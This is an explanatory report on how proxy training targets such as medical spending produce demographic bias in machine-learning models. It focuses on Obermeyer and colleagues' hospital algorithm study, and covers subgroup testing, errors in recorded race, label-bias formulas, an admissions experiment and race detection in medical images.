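# Demographic Bias from Proxy Training Targets, and How Dataset Audits and Subgroup Tests Detect It

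## What is a proxy target, and how can it put one group at a disadvantage?

A proxy target is the recorded quantity that a machine-learning model predicts in place of the thing its users want to know. For example, hospitals in the United States use commercial software to find the patients who most need extra nursing and appointments. The hospitals want to know how ill each patient will be, but insurance records don't contain that information. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used program whose developers trained it to predict medical spending, which the records do contain. This puts Black patients at a disadvantage because the health system spends less on them than on White patients who are just as ill. A Black patient therefore has to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score and the same offer of help.

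Programs of this kind use supervised learning. Developers collect past cases, each with a set of inputs, also called features (a patient's age, diagnoses, prescriptions), and one recorded answer, called the target or label. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the formula's outputs come as close as possible to the recorded targets. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write this as a search for the function f that minimises the average of J(f(x), y) over the training data, where x stands for the inputs, y for the recorded target and J for the penalty on each error. Developers then check the finished model on test cases that they kept out of training. This procedure never uses the true outcome, meaning what the users want to know. If y is spending, developers train the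 model to predict spending and test it on how well it predicts spending.

Researchers often write the true outcome as Y* and the proxy target as Y. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, list several such pairs: medical need and the cost of care, recidivism and re-arrest, creditworthiness and loan default, job performance and a supervisor's review. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) treats the true outcome as a cause of its proxies, so that illness leads to spending and crime leads to arrests. But spending also depends on transport, child care, trust in doctors and the doctors' own decisions. When these other causes vary at random from person to person, their effects tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but when they vary by group, they can cause label bias, a gap between proxy target and true outcome that differs systematically between groups. *Risk Scores,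 Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) points out that when the gap is not random, a model can predict the proxy well and still be inaccurate on the true outcome.

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition for patients in Group A, and $1,500 for patients in Group B. A model that predicts spending perfectly would give a score of $6,000 to a Group A patient with three conditions and a Group B patient with four. If the health system offers extra care to patients who score $6,000 or more, Group A patients with three conditions would get it, but Group B patients with three conditions would not, because they score only $4,500. More data or a better model would not help them, since the spending predictions are already perfect.

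### Two uses of the word "proxy"

The literature on fairness also uses "proxy" in a different sense. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) defines proxies as input features that correlate with a protected attribute such as gender or ethnicity. This report calls them proxy features. A name on a résumé can reveal a person's gender, and so can a browsing history, even if no single page in it would. A postcode is also a proxy feature wherever neighbourhoods are segregated.

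Deleting the group column from a dataset, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness", achieves little because proxy features remain. Ceccon and colleagues judge it ineffective for this reason, and they measure how strongly the remaining inputs encode the deleted attribute by training a second model to guess each person's group from those inputs alone. But a proxy feature is not harmful in itself. In medicine, a patient's sex can matter when interpreting symptoms, and a model that ignored every trace of it might serve patients worse.

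A developer has to check whether the model can infer a person's group from their postcode, and separately whether the same spending figure means the same thing for everyone. Developers can easily answer one of these questions and believe they have answered both. The developers of the hospital program left race out of its inputs, but the gap between Black and White patients arose anyway. Removing every proxy feature would not have made spending a measure of illness either.

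### Three routes to a group error

A model can be wrong about one group because its target means different things for different groups. Spending and arrests are both such targets. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so an arrest record reflects policing as well as crime.

A proxy target can also go wrong because a measuring instrument's errors differ between groups. *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025) notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, may overestimate it in people with darker skin. The faulty reading does harm whether it serves as the model's target or as one of its inputs.

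The remaining route is a difference between the training population, the people whose data the model learned from, and the people the model serves. Cu and colleagues mention that models that detect skin lesions are less accurate on darker skin, which their training images seldom show. A group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people on whom the model will be used.

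Suresh and Guttag call problems of target and instrument "measurement bias" and the problem of population "representation bias". They explain the difference with an invented pair of engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rates few women as suitable. Collecting more records of women does not help him, because the new records carry the same kind of ratings as the old ones. More data fixes a shortage of data but not a biased label, so a developer who has not worked out which problem is present may spend a lot of money on the wrong remedy. Problems of target and instrument can also need different remedies. A hospital can often replace a spending label with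 another column from its own records, whereas a sensor that misreads dark skin may need a new design.

Some group differences do not arise in any of these ways. Suresh and Guttag observe that even a perfect measure of crime might show more of it in poorer neighbourhoods, for historical reasons. A model that reproduced such a difference would be accurate, but people could still object to the use of its predictions. Better measurement would not settle that objection, which concerns the state of the world and what a model should do about it.

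### Measuring errors group by group

Researchers can check for these problems in two ways. A dataset audit examines the data, before or apart from training, for missing groups, biased labels and inputs that reveal a person's group. A subgroup test measures a model's errors separately for each group. The table below gives invented results for a model that flags patients as ill, tested on 900 people in Group A and 100 in Group B.

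| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Ill and missed | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Healthy but flagged | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 802 | 78 | 880 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 86% | 96% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 60% | 20% |

Accuracy is the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly. The model's 96% accuracy mostly reflects correct answers about healthy people, because most people in the table are healthy. A model that never flagged anyone would score 90%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share whom it misses. The model flags 90% of the ill people in Group A but only 40% of those in Group B, and this gap has little effect on overall accuracy because Group B is small. The estimate for Group B is also imprecise because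 the group includes only 20 ill people. The 95% confidence interval around its sensitivity runs from about 22% to 61%, and a subgroup test should report that interval along with the 40%.

A model is calibrated if its predictions match the observed values at each score. Suppose the model in the table gives every flagged patient an 80% chance of being ill and everyone else a 2% chance. It is calibrated for the patients as a whole, since 80 of the 100 flagged patients and 20 of the 900 others are ill. Calibration by group requires the same match within each group. The model fails this test because 1% of unflagged patients in Group A are ill, compared with 13% in Group B, so the 2% score greatly understates the risk for Group B.

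Obermeyer and colleagues express calibration by group as E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B], which means that at any given risk score R, the average value of Y is the same for White and Black patients. Whether a model passes this test depends on what Y measures. The model in the spending example above, which forecasts spending perfectly, passes if Y is spending and fails if Y is the number of chronic conditions. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that an algorithm can satisfy group fairness criteria while predicting the wrong quantity. This is a large part of why Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider bias from a mismeasured target harder to detect than other kinds, since the usual test data contain the same faulty label as the training data.

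A paired test needs no label. The tester gives a model two copies of one case that differ only in signs of group membership, and compares the outputs. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment in which Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang gave teams of language models the same emergency department case twice. One version described a 47-year-old male with chest pain, and the other added the word "Black". The teams treated the second version as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs, and their decision did not change in the other three. This shows that the word affects the output, but not which decision was right for the patient. A paired test would also find no difference in a model such as the hospital program, which never receives a patient's race and so gives both copies the same score.

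### How a person's group gets into the data

A subgroup test is only as accurate as the record of who belongs to each group. Self-reports are the preferred source. Obermeyer and colleagues used self-reported race from hospital records and counted anyone who identified as Black as Black. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025) report in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* that in many places a clerk instead decides from a surname or appearance. Often nobody records race or ethnicity at all. In one New York City health system with 2.5 million patients, 57.9% had neither recorded.

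Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked the parents of 4,333 children in Michigan for their child's race and compared the answers with the medical record. The two matched exactly for between 41% and 78% of children, depending on the health system. Merging the options into five or six categories raised the match to between 79% and 88%, so part of the mismatch came from long menus and multiple answers. Even then, of the children whose parents called them Black, the records listed only 71% to 91% as Black. This percentage is the sensitivity, as defined above, of the record rather than of a model. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a similar figure from other work, 70.9%. A subgroup test that uses such records leaves some Black patients out of their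 group and may count them in the comparison group, which can make a real gap harder to detect.

Race and ethnicity are social categories. The United States government's standard for these categories calls them "sociopolitical constructs" and disclaims any biological meaning. Skin tone is a physical trait that instruments can measure from reflected light. In *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity*, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,532 such measurements from eight self-defined ethnic groups. They looked for the closest colour to each measurement in another group. In the median comparison between two groups, 89.4% of measurements had a match that most observers could not tell apart. This method favours finding overlap, since one near match anywhere in the other group is enough, and some of the variety comes from measuring the palms, cheeks and forearms of the same people. The averages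 also differ: mean lightness was 39.6 in the African group, which overlapped least with the others, and 63.5 in the Japanese group. Race therefore gives some information about skin tone, but far too little to replace measuring it.

Judging skin tone by eye is an unreliable substitute. Cu and colleagues had three raters score photographs of 90 hospital patients on two common scales, the six-step Fitzpatrick scale and the ten-step Monk scale. Each rater was consistent, but agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.29 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. The raters also favoured the middle of the scale, while the patients placed themselves nearer its ends.

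Whether to record self-reported race or skin pigmentation depends on the cause of the error. Unequal spending arises from how a health system treats people and how easily they can use it, so self-reported race is a sensible variable for finding it. A pulse oximeter's light passes through skin pigment, so pigmentation is the better variable for testing the device. Testing it by race puts lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people in the same group and averages their errors. However, hospitals seldom have pigmentation data. Routine care neither measures pigmentation systematically nor records it consistently, according to *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*, and clinicians use race instead.

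## How did predicting medical costs understate Black patients' illness?

In the hospital case, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost the health system an average of $1,801 less a year, so software that predicted spending ranked them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the cause because they had the software's inputs, target and scores, along with the patients' medical records. Outside researchers seldom get all of these because most large-scale algorithms are proprietary, so they usually have to guess why a product treats two groups differently.

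### The patients and their scores

The records covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. In the main sample, 6,079 patients identified as Black, and 43,539 identified as White and no other race or ethnicity. All were insured, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers older people.

The software predicted each patient's total medical spending for the following year from a year of insurance data. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and costs, but not race. The hospital used these predictions as scores and automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in its care programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their doctors and asked them to consider whether the programme would help.

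The overall figures for scores and costs would not have raised suspicion. Black patients had slightly higher scores than White patients (the 52nd percentile on average, against the 50th) and cost more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They made up 17.7% of the patients above the automatic threshold but only 11.9% of the sample. However, they were much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses against 1.20. To find out whether the scores fully reflected this difference, the researchers had to compare Black and White patients with the same score.

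### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Costs at equal scores were much closer. Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. The software was therefore close to calibrated by group for spending, but not for illness.

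The spending gap of $1,801 a year is between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the gap was $1,144, so roughly a third of the original gap reflects which illnesses people had. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they received less care early on and more once they were seriously ill.

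Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point instead to poverty and to relations between Black patients and their doctors. As evidence for the second cause, they cite a trial in Oakland in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Their own study does not measure how much each cause contributes.

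The researchers then simulated what would happen if the gap in illness disappeared. They replaced White patients above a cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A better algorithm would probably produce a figure below 46.5%. The simulation uses the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict. It also replaces White patients only with Black patients, whereas a ranking by illness would also include some sicker White patients. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, 26.7% of its highest-risk group was Black.

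### Three targets for the same inputs

That model was part of an experiment on the choice of target. The researchers trained three models in the same way and on the same kinds of inputs, again without race. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest.

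The table shows what share of all costs and active conditions in the test data belonged to the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. A larger share means the model was better at finding the patients with the highest costs or the most active conditions.

| Target used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
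|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target. Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions reduced the share of total costs that the model found by about a quarter, increased the share of chronic conditions by about 40%, and barely affected the share of avoidable costs. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models as performing similarly across outcomes, which is accurate for avoidable costs but somewhat overstates the similarity for the other two. The Black share of the top group changed far more, nearly doubling from 14.1% to 26.7%. Only the target varied between the models, so it must account for the change.

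The model that predicted total costs was newly built from this hospital's data, while the commercial software was trained on national data. This is why the new model's top group was 14.1% Black, compared with 17.7% for the commercial software.

### How much did doctors correct?

The software did not make the final decision. Doctors saw information from their patients' records and could recommend someone with a lower score, so they had a chance to correct its errors. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black.

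The researchers compared this with several simulated ways of filling the same number of places:

| How patients enter the programme | Black share |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted costs, ignoring the original score | 17.2% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions, ignoring the original score | 29.2% |

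Actual enrolment barely differed from a random draw among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83), so they may have corrected none of it. Enrolment also depended on factors outside the doctors' control, such as which clinic a patient attended and whether their insurance continued, and the simulations leave out many such factors. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to rely on a doctor's review as a safeguard against a biased score.

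### The manufacturer's own test

The analysis covered a single hospital, which might have been unusual. The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This strongly confirms the original result, because the company had no obvious interest in finding a fault in its own product.

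The researchers and the company then changed the training target from future cost to an index that combined health and cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new target included health and the test measured health. The trial tested only the scores, so it does not show how many more Black patients received help or whether their health improved.

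### Was cost the wrong target?

The care programme was partly meant to save money, which gave hospitals a reason to look for expensive patients. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), UnitedHealth Group, which owns the product, similarly defended its cost model by saying the study had confirmed it to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

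Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, but they point out that these care programmes do not reduce all kinds of spending. The programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, and work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. Even a hospital that cared only about money would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs than total costs. In the experiment, the model trained on avoidable costs found 21.5% of them, against 18.7% for the model trained on total costs, and its top group had a larger share of Black patients.

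However, the financial argument does not fully support predicting illness instead. The model trained on chronic conditions found only 18.2% of avoidable costs, so a hospital that chose it would give up some possible savings to reach more of the sickest patients. Data cannot settle whether that is right, because the answer depends on what the care programme is for.

Hospitals want to enrol the patients who will benefit most, but none of the three targets measures benefit directly. Hospitals assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, and the experiment did not test that assumption. A person with five chronic conditions might gain less from a nurse's help than a person with two that are easier to control. The number of chronic conditions is therefore also a proxy for benefit, though a closer one than spending.

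### Could the measure of illness be biased too?

The researchers counted chronic conditions from diagnoses in the medical records, but people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so the count may have missed more of their illnesses. But they also made more emergency visits and spent more days in hospital, where doctors may record conditions that would otherwise go unnoticed. The count could therefore be wrong in either direction.

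Blood tests and blood pressure readings measure health without relying on a diagnosis. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, was 5.7 mmHg above White patients'. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier trials and long-term studies to estimate that such gaps correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar. Black patients also had worse results for kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol.

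The care programme might have affected these results by improving the health of the people who enrolled, but the researchers ruled out a large effect through several checks. A remaining weakness is that blood test results exist only when someone ordered the test, so patients who get very little care are missing from this evidence too. Still, five separate measures of health would be unlikely to point the same way if the difference in illness came only from record-keeping.

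### Have other researchers disputed the finding?

The strongest test might come from sceptics of fairness research in general. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, review seven disputed health algorithms and argue that two popular fairness tests can mislead. One compares how often an algorithm selects people from each group, and the other compares its error rates across groups.

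They illustrate the first problem with lung cancer screening, which they treat as worthwhile for people whose risk is above 2%. In their data, 74% of Black people and 62% of White people exceed that risk. To screen both groups at 62%, doctors would have to raise the threshold for Black people to about 2.6%, so some Black people who would benefit from screening would not get it. By the same reasoning, the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% in the hospital experiment does not by itself prove that the new target was fairer.

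But Coots and colleagues accept the hospital case as a genuine example of label bias, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the software directed help away from people who needed it more. They also agree that choosing a better target can fix the problem, at least in some circumstances. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* likewise treats the case as well established, and uses it to study how the choice of inputs matters when the target is cost.

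Independent teams cannot simply rerun the original analysis because the patients' records are confidential. Obermeyer and colleagues published their code and an artificial dataset that imitates the real one. Others can use these to check the method, but they would need another health system's records to test the finding.

### What has changed since 2019?

Predicting cost was normal across the industry. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar models. By industry estimates, tools of this general type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

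Star Tribune identified the algorithm in the study as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth sells through its Optum division. Officials responded quickly to the study. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. In the letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker asked two federal agencies and five of the largest health care companies in letters what they were doing about biased algorithms, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

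NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, reports in *Research Insights* that the researchers hoped other manufacturers would follow the one they had worked with, and that they offered free help removing bias from health care algorithms.

Progress seems to have been limited, at least in the first few years. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the Senate in February 2024, Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He did not name them or say how many there were, so it is hard to judge how widespread they were. He also reported that many developers still described models that predict cost as predicting "health risks" or "health needs", so a hospital that buys one may not realise that it is ranking patients by spending. In *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast episode from the health policy research organisation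 KFF, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since the study.

Obermeyer also argued in the testimony that cost-based scores understate the needs of anyone who has trouble getting care, including poorer, rural and less-educated patients. This is a plausible inference from how the error arises, but the 2019 study compared only Black and White patients.

Obermeyer wanted public insurance programmes such as Medicare to use their buying power to make developers state plainly what their algorithm predicts. Someone would also test its accuracy on independent data, overall and within protected groups. Buyers could do this without seeing how the algorithm works, since the test needs only its predictions and the patients' outcomes. He has a stake in this kind of testing because he co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that offers it as a free service with charitable funding.

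## Why does a model inherit label bias even when it is not told a person's group?

A model inherits label bias when its inputs carry information about a person's group. The hospital software never received a patient's race, but it received diagnoses and past costs, which both differed on average between Black and White patients. A short calculation shows how much of the error in a record passes into the score.

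### From a biased record to a biased score

Write the proxy target as Y = Y* + e, where Y* is the true outcome and e is the error in the record. Suppose the error depends only on a person's group, apart from random noise, and averages a points in Group A and b points in Group B. Training commonly penalises the square of each miss. Among people with the same inputs x, the score with the smallest average squared miss is their average recorded target, written E[Y | x], so a flexible model with plenty of data comes close to that average. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

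E[Y | x] = E[Y* | x] + E[e | x]

The people who share the inputs x are a mixture of the two groups, in the proportions P(A | x) and P(B | x). Each group brings its own average error into the mixture, which gives

E[Y | x] = E[Y* | x] + a·P(A | x) + b·P(B | x)

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) prove a general form of this result in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They show that the model's score is the sum of two terms. The first is the score the model would give if it had learned from the true outcome. The second is the inherited error, which is each group's average label error multiplied by the probability that someone with these inputs belongs to that group, added up over the groups.

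Suppose the records understate need by 2 points for everyone in Group B and are correct for Group A. The model then scores patients whose input profile makes them 90% likely to be in Group B 1.8 points too low on average, and those whose profile makes them 10% likely 0.2 points too low. If both profiles have an average need of 10, their scores are 8.2 and 9.8.

The penalty depends on a person's inputs, not their group. A Group A patient with the first profile also loses 1.8 points, even though nobody understated that patient's need. Group B still loses more on average. If the two profiles are equally common, Group B loses an average of 1.64 points and Group A loses 0.36. A model that received the group as an input would take 2 points from Group B and none from Group A, so deleting the group column only shrinks the gap from 2 points to 1.28.

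If the inputs instead reveal nothing about group, so that every profile is equally likely to belong to either one, everyone's score falls by 1 point. Scores fall equally for equally needy people, and the ranking does not change. A programme with a fixed number of places would still choose the right patients, but one that accepts everyone above a fixed score would accept too few.

Real errors may also depend on x, in which case the formula still holds but a and b vary from one profile to the next. In the earlier spending example, the health system spent $500 less on each condition for patients in Group B. Among patients whose profiles are 90% likely to belong to Group B, one with a single condition would score $450 too low and one with four conditions would score $1,800 too low, so the error is largest for the sickest patients.

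Label errors that depend on a model's inputs can distort its ranking of people even when those inputs don't include group. If admissions officers undervalue public service, a model trained on their scores will undervalue it too. If women do more public service than men, the model will underrate women more on average, whether or not it is given applicants' gender.

### An experiment with university admissions

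Isley and colleagues tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the true outcome. They made a biased proxy target by adding points to men's scores and subtracting points from women's, with some random noise. The average change ranged from 0 to 2.5 points in each direction, so the bias favoured men by up to 5 points on average.

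The researchers converted résumés, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a document. This gave them about 1,000 numbers for each applicant. They left out gender and other explicit demographic details, then trained a model to guess gender from the embeddings. Given one man and one woman picked at random, the model had a 99.6% chance of correctly telling which was which, a measure called AUC (area under the curve). Guessing would score 50%.

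The researchers then ran a paired test, making a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and similar cues. The switch changed the estimated probability that the applicant was male by 0.91 on average. According to the formula, the gap between the two versions' scores should grow by about 1.8 points for every point added to men's scores and taken from women's, and the measured gap roughly matched this prediction. When the researchers simulated admitting the top 20%, the share of women fell to almost zero at the largest bias. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men took the places of better qualified women.

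The researchers injected the kind of error that the formula assumes, so this agreement is not evidence of what form bias takes in real records. The experiment does show how much information about gender ordinary application documents contain.

Replacing names and gendered words with neutral ones did not solve the problem, because a model could still guess gender from the redacted documents with an AUC of 81.3%. Redaction also makes the male and female versions of a document identical, so a paired test that compares the two finds no bias even if the model has learned from subtler cues to prefer men.

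Another approach, orthogonalisation, adjusts the embeddings so that none of the numbers in them correlates with gender. This pushes each group's share of admissions towards its share of applicants, which reduces the number of women admitted if the women who apply are better qualified on average. Marginalisation instead averages the model's predictions for the male and female versions of an application. It passes the paired test by construction, but it admitted substantially fewer women and a weaker class than the researchers' own method.

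Together with admissions staff, the researchers drew up a rubric of 396 measures that ought to count, such as grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of a recommendation. A language model scored every application on each measure, and the prediction model used these scores instead of the embeddings. The prediction model then showed virtually no bias in the paired test. Gender was much harder to predict from the rubric scores than from the embeddings, with an AUC of 61.7%. At every level of injected bias, this method selected the class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. Judged by earlier grades and standardised test results, it did well but was not always the best. The pattern held with other kinds of model, with a second embedding system and with a bias by race instead of gender.

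A rubric protects less against error that is tied to something the rubric records. In another simulation, the researchers gave extra points to applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric recorded each applicant's subject, so the model learned to over-reward those three. It still passed the paired test, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the bonus grew, eventually below that of the classes the embedding models admitted. Building a rubric also takes a lot of expert time, and the evidence so far comes from a single master's programme.

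### When a missing input looks like label bias

Even with no injected bias, the embedding model failed the paired test. It scored the male version of an application about 0.64 points below the female version, with a margin of 0.56. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some qualification that admissions officers valued and that women in this pool had more often. Signs of gender then helped predict the score by standing in for the missing information.

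The researchers show how this happens in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The gap in a paired test equals the average change in each input between the two versions, multiplied by that input's weight and summed over all inputs. A gendered word gets a weight if it helps predict the target for any reason, even if only because the model lacks a better input. Models that also had fuller information about academic performance showed almost no bias, which supports this explanation. The explanation also accounts for why marginalisation worked poorly, since it treated the gap as unfair to men and corrected it in a way that disadvantaged women.

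Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring tool that penalised résumés containing the word "women's". People usually blame biased hiring decisions in the training data, but Isley and colleagues point out that a lack of job-relevant inputs could have produced the same penalty. A developer would need better labels if the hiring decisions were the cause and better inputs if job-relevant information was missing, but could not tell which from a paired test alone.

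### Can a model read race from an X-ray?

A developer can list the obvious signs of gender in a document, but medical images have no such obvious signs of race. Radiologists widely believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict self-reported race from several kinds of scan. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and the chest X-ray results held up on data from other hospitals.

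The researchers could not find the source of the signal. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build combined reached only about 0.65. The networks still performed well on images that the researchers had filtered until radiologists could not recognise them as X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of an image was almost as informative as the whole, so redacting parts of the image is unlikely to remove the signal. But the finding does not extend to every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but not race.

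Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to identify race, whereas a diagnostic model learns to identify disease. Their experiments did not establish their claim that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different results for different racial groups. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a network's ability to identify race does not prove that it uses race to make a diagnosis. A network first converts an image into features and then combines them into a diagnosis, and the features may contain information about race that the final step ignores.

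Glocker and colleagues also found that part of the gap between racial groups came from the test data. In one large X-ray collection, their model wrongly labelled 25% of Black patients' abnormal images and 19% of White patients' as showing no disease. When they rebalanced the test set by race, age and disease frequency, the figures were 21% and 20%. Rebalancing only partly removed the gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found racial gaps in false positive rates even when the network that produced the features had random weights. Such gaps can therefore arise even if the network has not learned to recognise race.

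For age and sex, there is better evidence that models use the information they can detect. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) removed information about age and sex from the features of six image models and retrained the disease classifiers on the rest. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of model and task. This might have happened because the classifiers had used age as a shortcut, or because ageing and disease change images in similar ways. Sharma therefore repeated the test on pairs of ill and healthy patients matched by age and sex, so that neither helped to predict disease. The loss became too small to detect, which points to a shortcut. In the smallest dataset, Sharma could match the 79 pairs only by age.

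*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) likewise found that removing demographic information from X-ray features narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often a model classified ill patients as healthy. These classifiers learned to use age and sex because both helped to predict the recorded diagnosis. If the diagnoses had contained errors that varied with age, the classifiers could have learned those too. The evidence that diagnostic models use race in this way is less clear, although the images plainly contain information about race.

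### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every input they have, expecting it to ignore those that don't help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* proves that extra inputs can make predictions of the true outcome worse when the training target is biased. Suppose the records understate need by 2 points for Group B, the two groups have equal numbers of patients, and the inputs reveal nothing about group. Every score is then 1 point too low, which adds 1 to the average squared error in predicting true need. If the developer adds a postcode that reveals each patient's group but has no bearing on need, the scores become correct for Group A and 2 points too low for Group B. The added error rises to an average of (0 + 4) / 2 = 2, even though the model now predicts the records more accurately.

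The theorem covers any set of existing inputs x and any added inputs z:

change in squared error on the true outcome = G − 2C

G, which is never negative, is the improvement in squared error on the proxy target. C is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome among people with the same x, so it is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. If C is zero or negative, the added inputs cannot help. In the postcode example, G is 1 and C is 0, so the error rises by 1. If Group B patients really were 3 points needier than Group A patients with the same x, a model without the postcode would miss that difference, and adding the postcode would reduce the extra error from 3.25 to 2.

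When a single input enters the model linearly, a simpler rule is that developers should leave it out if, among people who match on the other inputs, it is uncorrelated with the true outcome or has opposite correlations with the true outcome and the proxy. For example, of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. Developers can measure the correlation with the proxy, but they usually have to assume the correlation with the true outcome or estimate it by collecting true outcomes for a small sample. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, the rule does not apply, and more inputs generally help.

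The researchers tested this on the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 inputs and another to predict them from 128, with past costs, age, sex and race removed. At every programme size, the second model selected more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Because the first model received race directly, this comparison does not isolate the effect of proxy features.

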